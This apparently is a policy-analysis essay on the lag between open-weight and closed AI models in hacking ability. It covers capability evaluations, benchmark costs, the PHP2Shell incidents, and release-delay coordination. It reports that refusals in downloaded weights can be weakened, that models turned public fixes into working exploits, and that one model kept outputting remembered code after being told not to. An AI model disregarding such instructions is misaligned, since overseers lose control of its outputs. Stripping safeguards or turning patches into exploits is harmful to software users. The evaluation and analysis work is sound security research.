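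The simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The network also has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

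V4-Pro did worse on the network than the summary figure suggests. It fell below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. The best closed models had therefore passed V4-Pro's level more than seven months before its release.

The lag probably shrank between 2025 and 2026, but the evidence is weak. The later range is based on two models and overlaps with the earlier range, which comes from internal tests. AISI also says that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat April's jumps.

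### General ability and hacking ability

Most estimates of the lag concern AI in general. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts it at about four months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, uses other organisations' data to estimate four to eight months. DeepSeek said its V4 was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put America's lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Sacks was comparing countries, which is slightly different because Chinese companies can also keep models closed.

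An estimate of how far a model lags overall can overstate or understate its lag in hacking. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

Kimi K3 had the opposite profile, strong on general tests but weak on the hacking tests that AISI ran in July with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench as its Chrome test, a benchmark built at Carnegie Mellon University that also gives credit for partial progress. The Decoder gives the exact scores: the leading American models averaged 76.2%, K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%.

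On AISI's simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which matters to defenders. Mythos Preview had done so in April, so measured by its best run, K3 was only a little over three months behind. The best closed models completed the attack in six or seven runs out of ten.

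UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder wrote that the results fit AISI's range of four to seven months. That may be right, but a wide gap in points doesn't establish how many months K3 lags.

### Did GLM-5.3 catch up with Mythos Preview?

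Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, Zhipu tested and strengthened its safeguards, and selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. This was a very short staged release. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, as in the earlier example, they would fix about a tenth of them in two weeks. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were released.

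A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. The table shows its results alongside those from Zhipu and the AI security company Irregular.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
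|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | Zhipu | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: average score | Zhipu | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic's own exploit test | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |

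Zhipu's figures appear in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's ExploitBench result comes from Kumari's (2026) *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

Anthropic's comparison supports the claim fairly well for writing exploits. Chance could easily produce a difference of six successes in 410 attempts, or of two in 100. GLM-5.3 was also clearly ahead of its predecessors. On Anthropic's own test, Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 and two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, had no successes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

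Anthropic is not a neutral tester, since it had asked Congress to penalise its Chinese competitors, but it also sells Mythos for security work and gains little by exaggerating how good a free alternative is. NIST, an American government agency, reached a compatible result. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for such tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Counting back four months from August gives April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

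GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but not Mythos 5, the best restricted model available in August. By Zhipu's own figures, it trailed Mythos 5 by nearly 24 points on ExploitBench. The two were level on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

Whole attacks on a network were harder still. Irregular's 13 scenarios required a model to choose its own approach, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Kimi K3 had completed one in August. According to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, though the tests were not identical. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) explains that Irregular had seen a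 similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out eight months before GLM-5.3, so the lag on these scenarios may be about twice NIST's estimate.

People had said much the same about GLM-5.2 in June. SecureWorld reports that tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting in the *Wall Street Journal* placed that model in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview at detecting flaws. On that evidence, the lag behind Mythos Preview would be about two months if measured by the ability to find flaws, but nearly five months, until GLM-5.3, if a complete exploit is required.

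Both figures are shorter than Anthropic had forecast. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and the weights of GLM-5.3 came out less than three months later. The forecast could still prove right, since it was about many companies and GLM-5.3 comes from only one. But an attacker needs only one such model, so defenders who planned around the forecast would have expected at least three months more than they got.

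### The Vals tests of November

In November 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a test that seemed to show an even smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a report in *Wired*, describes two simulated company networks. In the harder test, a model had to use one company's network to reach another's. An OpenAI model available only to approved users achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%.

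These figures are averages over the two networks, according to the Russian-language site the-geek.ru. On the harder network, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). If both networks count equally in the averages, OpenAI's model achieved about 75% on the easier network and DeepSeek's about 78%. The eight-point gap would then combine a slight DeepSeek lead on the easier network with a 19-point deficit on the harder one.

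Even the smaller deficit can't be converted into a lag in time without scores for older closed models. It may also understate OpenAI's lead, because the restricted model may not be GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model that OpenAI released in the same month. Mediafax calls it GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which suggests a general model with fewer blocks.

Vals AI also tests how well models find and repair flaws. In half of its *CyberBench* (2026), a model has to produce a file that makes a program crash, and in the other half it has to repair the program without breaking anything else. GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0%, Kimi K3 75.2% and GLM-5.3 72.1%. K3 was about three points behind GPT-6 Sol, whereas it trailed the leading American models by 44 points on ExploitBench. Making a program crash is an early step towards an exploit, and models that are almost equal at that step can still differ greatly at later ones.

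An open-weight model came first in one test from late November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security planted flaws in specially built web applications and gave seven models three runs each. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, each found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference was one flaw, 13 against 12. A Security did not test any Anthropic models.

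### What the models cost

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use. On AISI's simulated network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But V4-Pro also made less progress for that lower price, so AISI's cost figures for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time are a fairer comparison.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
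|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

On Vals' two networks, an attempt with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, while an attempt with OpenAI's model cost $17 to $46. In A Security's test, V4.1 Flash cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost $9.54 to $31.85.

But these savings come mostly from DeepSeek. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 per flaw in A Security's test, more than the cheapest closed model. On Vals AI's test of finding and repairing flaws, it cost $2.69 per task, twice as much as GPT-6 Sol, and scored lower. On the same test, the open-weight V4.1 Flash had almost no price advantage over GPT-6 Luna, a small closed model. V4.1 Flash scored 73.7% at 11 cents per task, and Luna scored 76.3% at 13 cents.

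A low price can partly make up for unreliability. If a model completes an attack in one run out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, and each run is independent, ten runs give it about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying works well against a simulated network, but each failure on a real network might alert the defenders. Retrying also doesn't help a model that never succeeds.

The prices also leave out human labour and hardware. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, to write an exploit for Chrome flaws that were already public. This cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. It took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention. The researchers were experts, and a novice might need far longer.

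Most of these prices are for using a model on a company's servers, where the company can still monitor its customers. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring has to run a private copy. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, more than four times as many as GPT-3, and Tom's Hardware notes that running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed with its refusals removed would take an enormous amount of computing power. So the private copies that worry defenders most are often more expensive to use than hosted models.

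### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Open-weight models do best at finding flaws and worst at long attacks, so a tester can get a small or large gap by choosing the task. Test conditions also affect the measured gap.

A model with more tokens can try more approaches, and in earlier AISI tests, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. If closed models make better use of a long run, a low limit makes the gap between them and open-weight models look smaller than it is. AISI checked for this on its short tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before.

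Testers also differ in how hard they work to get the best from a model. AISI made no special effort with the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The gain from such effort can be large. AISI found that in late 2024, the best software outsiders had built around models raised average success on a programming test by almost 40% over a basic set-up. Anyone can keep improving the tools around an open-weight model, or fine-tune it for hacking, so its lag can shrink after release.

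Safeguards can make the gap look smaller than it is, because a closed model that refuses a task looks as if it can't do it. In July, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but Vals AI counts refusals as failures. On its list, Opus 5.5 scores 55.4% in its ordinary form and 74.6% in a version apparently meant for Anthropic's vetted users. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 41.1%, far below Kimi K3, although Irregular's results suggest that Astra is much better at carrying out attacks.

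Scores with safeguards on show what a person without approval can get, and for that person, Kimi K3 may already be the better hacking tool. Scores with safeguards off are the right ones for estimating how long an ability stayed out of open-weight models.

A model can also score well by remembering an answer. When Irregular hid flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The remembered code sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. In other tests, it repeatedly output remembered code after being told not to. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so this makes all the scores less reliable without necessarily favouring either kind of model. A Security avoided the problem by building new applications for its test.

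All of these lags are measured between release dates, but companies have models before they release them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July using GPT-5.6 Sol and what the company called "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If a closed developer finishes a model three months before announcing it, and an open-weight rival matches it four months after the announcement, the real lead is seven months. The open-weight developer may also have unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese companies could quite possibly have very good models in private. If the rival had finished its model a month before releasing the weights, the lead would be six months.

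The months when a model is hidden help outside defenders only if they have access to it during that time. For the companies in Project Glasswing, the useful period began around 7 April, when they could start searching their code with Mythos Preview. For everyone admitted in June, it began at least eight weeks later. The weights of GLM-5.3 were public by the end of August.

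## What followed when comparable weights could be downloaded

By 2 September 2026, days after Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, people had downloaded them 94,403 times. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, had 441,348 downloads, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. These counts overstate the number of users, since one person can download a model repeatedly. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers showed a user could weaken the model's refusals and keep most of its ordinary abilities. That month the blogger jyn warned in *a year to fix security* that Project Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time.

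In the third week of October, a run of serious security problems led people online to call the month "Black October". Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* notes that these incidents differed in kind, scale and date. In one, attackers had tampered with a software vendor's update servers between April and July, before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Separating the flaws people found, the flaws they disclosed and fixed, and the attacks that did damage makes the incidents easier to judge.

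### Who found the flaws in PHP

The most alarming case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. An attacker could use them to take control of a server. Sundararajan's *Black October* attributes the discovery to Calif, an AI firm that used OpenAI's leading models as part of Patch the Planet, and Wiz, a Google-owned security company that used in-house models. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) names the OpenAI model as GPT-5.6 Sol.

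People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody could make one work. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying fault for two years but had not thought it urgent, according to the PHP Foundation's review. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

Defenders were therefore using the models credited with the discovery, and no account connects the discovery with GLM-5.3. The episode offers evidence both for and against restricted access. Defenders found the flaws and had a fix ready before anyone could confirm a successful attack. But selected organisations had by then been searching software with Mythos Preview for six months, and flaws this serious still remained in one of the most widely used programs on the internet.

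### Disclosure and repair

On 20 October the maintainers announced an emergency update about 18 hours before it was due, so that website owners could prepare to install it. But Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that somebody accidentally released a video demonstrating the attack, and that other people used AI to work out the flaw from it. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early. Governments advised owners to take their sites down in the meantime, and several European government websites went offline.

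The official fix came out on 21 October, but 73% of PHP installations were running old versions that the maintainers no longer supported. Volunteers prepared fixes for some of these versions. Many other old installations will probably stay open to attack for years.

Disclosures of flaws were rising well beyond PHP. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #84*, cites research by Google's threat analysts, who found that AI had doubled the monthly number of publicly disclosed flaws during 2026. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports that the security firm VulnCheck also measured a doubling from the year before.

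A doubling of disclosures mostly measures how much defenders have found, not how much the danger has grown. The flaws already existed, and each repair leaves one fewer for attackers to use. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, took roughly this view. He told Reuters to expect a couple of years in which the sky would seem to be falling every week, but called the wave a net positive. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the file-transfer tool curl, said the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard for criminals to use.

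Others were gloomier. Jason Clinton, a senior security officer at Anthropic, wrote that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought people could fix all the bugs, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in such warnings because they sell models for finding and fixing flaws, but the warnings are not obviously wrong after a week in which volunteers had to repair much of the web.

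### Attacks that did damage

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that decoy servers Amazon runs to attract and study hackers recorded the first attempts to use the PHP flaws on 17 October. Somebody outside the group preparing the fix may therefore have already known about the flaws, although Clubic's *PHP2Shell* says the tools in those early attempts seemed unable to succeed. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and eventually millions. One program can try a great many addresses, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of damage.

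Confirmed successes were much rarer. On 22 October the security firm Hunt.io believed that the criminals it tracked had failed to build a working tool, while Prince had seen only anecdotal evidence of break-ins. Two days later a researcher at the AI search company Perplexity watched attackers run commands on three decoys that he had made easy to attack. The American cybersecurity agency CISA then added the flaws to its list of flaws used in real attacks, but named no victims. Palo Alto Networks' research team had linked a breach at a European government body to PHP2Shell but withdrew the claim on 25 October, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026).

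The first report of real victims came from the security firm Dream, which said that Chinese attackers had broken into 25 servers, some belonging to organisations affiliated with the American government. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that the attacks were not automated, so an AI agent probably did not carry them out, though the attackers could have used a model to prepare.

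Twenty-five servers is very few compared with millions of attempts. The count also includes only the servers that one company found, and the attackers may have kept their access.

The evidence about AI's part in the month's other events is thinner than the headlines suggested.

| Event | AI's reported part | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| eMudhra, an Indian authority that issues website certificates, had used keys short enough to guess | Somebody "possibly" found them with AI | eMudhra |
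| GitLab and Oracle fixed very serious flaws in GitLab's software and in Java | AI "probably" helped to find them | Hindustan Times |
| Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its largest update ever | Claude apparently helped to find many of them | Center for AI Safety |
| A criminal broke into more than 100 companies | AI agents worked on their own | Reuters, cited by the Center for AI Safety |
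| A hacker attacked hundreds of organisations | An AI tool called ARTEX automated the attacks | Microsoft, cited by the Center for AI Safety |
| Attackers disrupted refrigerators in French supermarkets | Speculation only | Nobody has confirmed it |

The two campaigns against companies are the best evidence that AI was helping attackers as well as defenders, but the Center for AI Safety does not name the model used in either. The attackers might have used open weights, or a closed model through a stolen account, and the campaigns count against the release of GLM-5.3 only if they used open weights. The supermarket attack is even weaker evidence. Researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working attacks on the same refrigerators in 28 minutes, for about $6. Their work shows that AI would have made the attack easy, but not whether the attackers used it.

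### Lambert's claim that the world would have been "fine"

Shortly before this run of incidents, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April. He expected that a release would have sped up existing trends and led to more security incidents, but not to a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was GLM-5.3. He judged that it was as capable as Mythos Preview and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public sign that much had changed. He added that the people warning about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and seemed likely to be wrong.

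Lambert had been more cautious in the spring. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that a Mythos-level open model was a more complicated case than earlier scares, such as the one over GPT-4, because the threat to computer systems was no longer hypothetical.

Readers objected strongly after the October disclosures, and on 30 October Lambert returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He quotes three of the warnings he had been answering. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such abilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos because attackers would learn of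 unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. Lambert considered this last warning the most reasonable, and thought the chaos had so far affected only those who run large digital products.

He largely stood by his earlier post, but said he was nervous about it and was no security expert. He regretted not defining "fine". He now expected the software industry to go through an expensive, forced change in how it works. He wrote that someone who already expected a difficult period could call that fine, but for anyone else the word understated it. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had described a new period of instability without predicting ruin.

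He distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. The events of October came closer to the second than he acknowledged, because several government websites went offline, although their owners shut them down temporarily as a precaution. In the same post he mentioned a suspected theft of billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but gave it little weight because that industry has a long history of such thefts.

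The prediction he set out to test also has a problem, because neither Wiblin nor Anthropic had said that GLM-5.3 would cripple anything by October. Wiblin was talking about criminals getting Mythos in April, and Anthropic gave no date for the consequences it feared. The quiet weeks of September are still evidence against the most frightening reading of their words, which many people, including officials, seem to have taken from them.

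### Why a quiet September may prove little

If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, people could have used it on software that almost nobody had searched for flaws with a model that good. GLM-5.3 arrived nearly five months later. In the meantime, Glasswing's partners and others had found and reported thousands of flaws, and Mowshowitz had supported the restricted release in *Claude Mythos #2* for this purpose. If that work prevented damage, Lambert is treating the delay's success as evidence that it was unnecessary.

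The strength of this reply depends on how fast defenders repaired the flaws. At the faster rate in the earlier example, they would have fixed about two thirds of them in that time, but at the slower rate only about 9%. In the one detailed count, from May, open-source maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and nobody has published a comparable figure for August. The head start probably helped most with browsers and operating systems, whose owners repair them quickly, but it had not helped PHP.

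GLM-5.3 may also be a poor stand-in for Mythos Preview. The two scored alike at writing exploits, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the open model six to seven months behind the leading closed models on an index that combines several tests of hacking ability. Counting back from August, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By this measure, Lambert's experiment has not yet happened.

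Harm can also come to light slowly. Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security company Dvuln, explained in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that companies usually confirm a break-in weeks or months later, after investigating. A patch doesn't remove an intruder, which is why Amazon told PHP users to search their records back to 17 October. The attackers who tampered with the software vendor's update servers had finished in July, and the case was still being reported in October. Someone who looked for damage in early October, five or six weeks after the weights came out, would have missed an attack that took months to surface.

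Finding a flaw is only one step of an attack. Lambert relied on this point, since a criminal with a working browser exploit must still get people to visit a harmful page. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* lists choosing a target, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as further steps that take time and money. An opinion article from April, The Indian Express' *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, adds that most successful attacks use known but unpatched flaws. This helps explain why thousands of new flaws did not lead to thousands of disasters. But Anthropic also argues that writing the exploit used to hold attackers back most, because few people had the skill. Criminals have long experience with the other steps, and may simply need some months to build the new tool into their work.

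Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a different case for tolerating the risk. It argues that waiting to see harm before acting would be foolish with a hostile superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminals who use open models to hack people, by contrast, cause visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars of it, and society can respond as it already does to everyday hacking. This is a fair reason to treat the two dangers differently, but it is less reassuring about any one model, because the response can't include taking back the weights.

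### How long a fix takes to reach users

Open weights have so far made the clearest difference with known flaws that nobody has patched yet. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a repair before users receive it. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch AI researchers Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use that gap. They gave it each Firefox version released between 17 September and 26 October, some simple tools, and only the information that was public on the day of release. After a first instruction, the model worked without help (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). It produced a working attack on each of the six versions, and each attack could have taken files from a user's computer. Each cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers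 allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attack took 12 hours.

Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but did so imperfectly. They spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preparation and early trials, and they know a good deal about getting results from models. The six successes were also not fully independent, since the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. The team reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attempts should be harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on those too.

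Even with these limits, the result is more worrying than a benchmark score because the model succeeded against software that about 200 million people were using at the time. The requests triggered no safeguards at any of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Zhipu.

Anthropic had run a similar study with its restricted model, Mythos Preview. The model turned eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits, and eight of 21 fixes to Windows, whose code is not public. According to Anthropic, the Firefox fixes reached users a median of 19 days after they were made. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, users are exposed for the other 17, and for longer if they put off restarting the browser. Anthropic chose Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. Companies typically take many weeks or months to fix the specialised software they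 depend on.

Glasswing and Daybreak help defenders produce many fixes, but attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw it repairs. This mattered little when few people could turn a fix into an exploit. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, a flaw remains useful to attackers until users install the fix, so a restricted release has to get fixes installed as well as written. The earlier calculation counted a flaw as closed once defenders had fixed it, which overstated the defenders' advantage.

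Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, releasing them faster, and not repairing several flaws at once if an attacker could use them together. Firefox and Chrome now both update weekly. On 29 October Mozilla said it would also schedule some repairs to reduce the overlap between the periods in which attackers can study different layers of its defences (Thomas, *Firefox*). The researchers do not say whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

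### The case that open models equip defenders

Open models give defenders some advantages that no vetting programme can match. Nobody can withdraw them, they can run on a hospital's or ministry's own computers without sending code to an American company, and users can adapt them to their own systems. The Indian Express article made this case for India in April, when Indian commentators were urging the government to ask for a place in Glasswing. It argued that a country that relies on Mythos can lose its defences whenever American policy changes. That summer, the export-control directive interrupted access to Anthropic's models, which made the worry look well founded.

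The article also cited work suggesting that the best model is often unnecessary. The security firm Aisle reported that smaller open-weight models could reproduce many of the findings Anthropic had publicised, and researchers using a coordinated group of Kimi K2.5 models reported ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. The Chrome result is more impressive, because a researcher reproducing a finding already knows there is something to find.

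At least one such model has been used to defend against a real attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, argues that the systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated. Other companies have begun to release open-weight models built for defence, including Cisco's Antares, which searches code for flaws, and Mistral's Shieldstral, a small classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

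Delangue has also made a more careful argument, in which he expects models like Mythos to help defenders more in open-source software and attackers more in closed software. Makers of closed software have relied partly on outsiders being unable to read its code, and AI can increasingly read it. Anthropic's results with Windows are consistent with what he expects for closed software. For defenders to benefit more in open-source software, projects need people who can fix the flaws the models find, and PHP had one full-time employee.

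So far, there is clearer evidence that AI helps defenders than that open weights do. OpenAI's models found the PHP flaws, Claude apparently found many of Microsoft's, and GPT-6 Cyber found the latest serious ones in Firefox. Open models matter most to defenders who can't get or afford those systems. These defenders rarely publish how they work, so open models may help more than it appears.

### Telling a successful delay from an exaggerated danger

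If little damage follows the release of GLM-5.3, supporters of the delay can say that it worked, and Lambert can say that the danger was never that great. Counting disclosures can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expected defenders to find many flaws.

Because the weights of GLM-5.3 and the old versions of most open-source programs are public, a researcher could test this directly by having the model attack important software as it stood in early April and again as it stood at the end of August. If the model breaks into many of the April versions and few of the August ones, the repairs made in between removed real opportunities for attackers. If it does about equally well against both, the five months made little difference, and something else has kept the damage down. The researcher would have to check that the model had not learned about the April flaws from its training data.

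The pattern of victims would also help show whether early access to Mythos Preview protected software. If attackers from now on mostly break into software whose owners lacked early access, and did not favour such software before, early access probably protected the rest. A similar rate of attacks on both groups would suggest that it made little difference. The comparison has to account for the best-defended companies having received access first.

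Investigators could do more to establish which models attackers use. Their published summary names ARTEX but not the model behind it. If investigators look for traces of open models in serious break-ins and have seldom found any by mid-2027, after criminals have had GLM-5.3 and its successors for most of a year, Lambert's view will be much stronger, at least for models of this level. If they often find such traces, and losses from hacking rise faster than they did before September 2026, then the danger was real and some of the damage was delayed.

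The next open-weight models will provide further evidence because they will follow their closed rivals by different intervals. Epoch's researchers expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November and thought the model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If open-weight models released soon after a closed one do more harm than those released later, the delay is useful.

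## Whether developers or governments can make a delay hold

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but by the end of August 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, which wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview did. Zhipu determined that date by publishing the weights, and a promise from OpenAI and Google to withhold their best models for another year would not have changed it.

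A capability becomes public as soon as one developer both has it and stops withholding it. Suppose three developers finish similar models in months 0, 3 and 5, and plan to wait 24 months, 12 months and half a month before release. Their models would come out in months 24, 15 and 5.5, so the public would get the capability in month 5.5. Doubling the second developer's wait would not change that date, but adding six months to the third's would move it to month 11.5. A reckless developer that is three years behind would not affect it either. The date depends on the least cautious developer among those that are already capable, so any attempt to prolong the delay has to get that developer to wait longer.

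### The unilateralist's curse

A release can come too early even if every developer means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences or build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too dangerous, but one scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, which makes it public despite the others' caution.

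Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that n developers each have to judge this for themselves. If each has a probability p of wrongly concluding that release is safe, the chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing the model in error, the chance that at least one does so is 41% with five developers and 88% with twenty. To bring the five-developer figure down to 10%, each would have to cut its chance of error to about 2%.

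The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would be wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay at 10%. Real developers' errors are partly correlated, because they read the same research and run similar tests but weigh the results differently.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also assume that everyone wants the best for the world and differs only in judgement. A company that earns money from a release, or hopes to use it to catch up with a rival, has other reasons to conclude that the release is safe. These incentives raise p, and sharing evidence won't lower it.

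Their general remedy is that anyone who could act alone should be less willing to do so than their own judgement suggests. Ideally, the members of the group would share their information and reasons before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can still consider what the others' inaction implies. The only developer convinced that a release is safe has probably underestimated the danger, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's value. A developer can also defer to the group or to an institution while still disagreeing with it, much as Connor Leahy did in 2019.

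Developers could prevent most bad releases by deferring to a majority vote. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one makes that mistake, but less than a 1% chance that three or more do. Giving every developer a veto would prevent even more bad releases, but it would also block many good ones. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release to be dangerous, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

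Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that mavericks acting alone have often brought about what people later recognised as progress, so history may not have gone better if everyone had followed their principle. This objection is weaker for published weights than for most discoveries, because a developer that has waited too long can still release the weights but can't take them back once they are published.

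### Voluntary coordination since 2019

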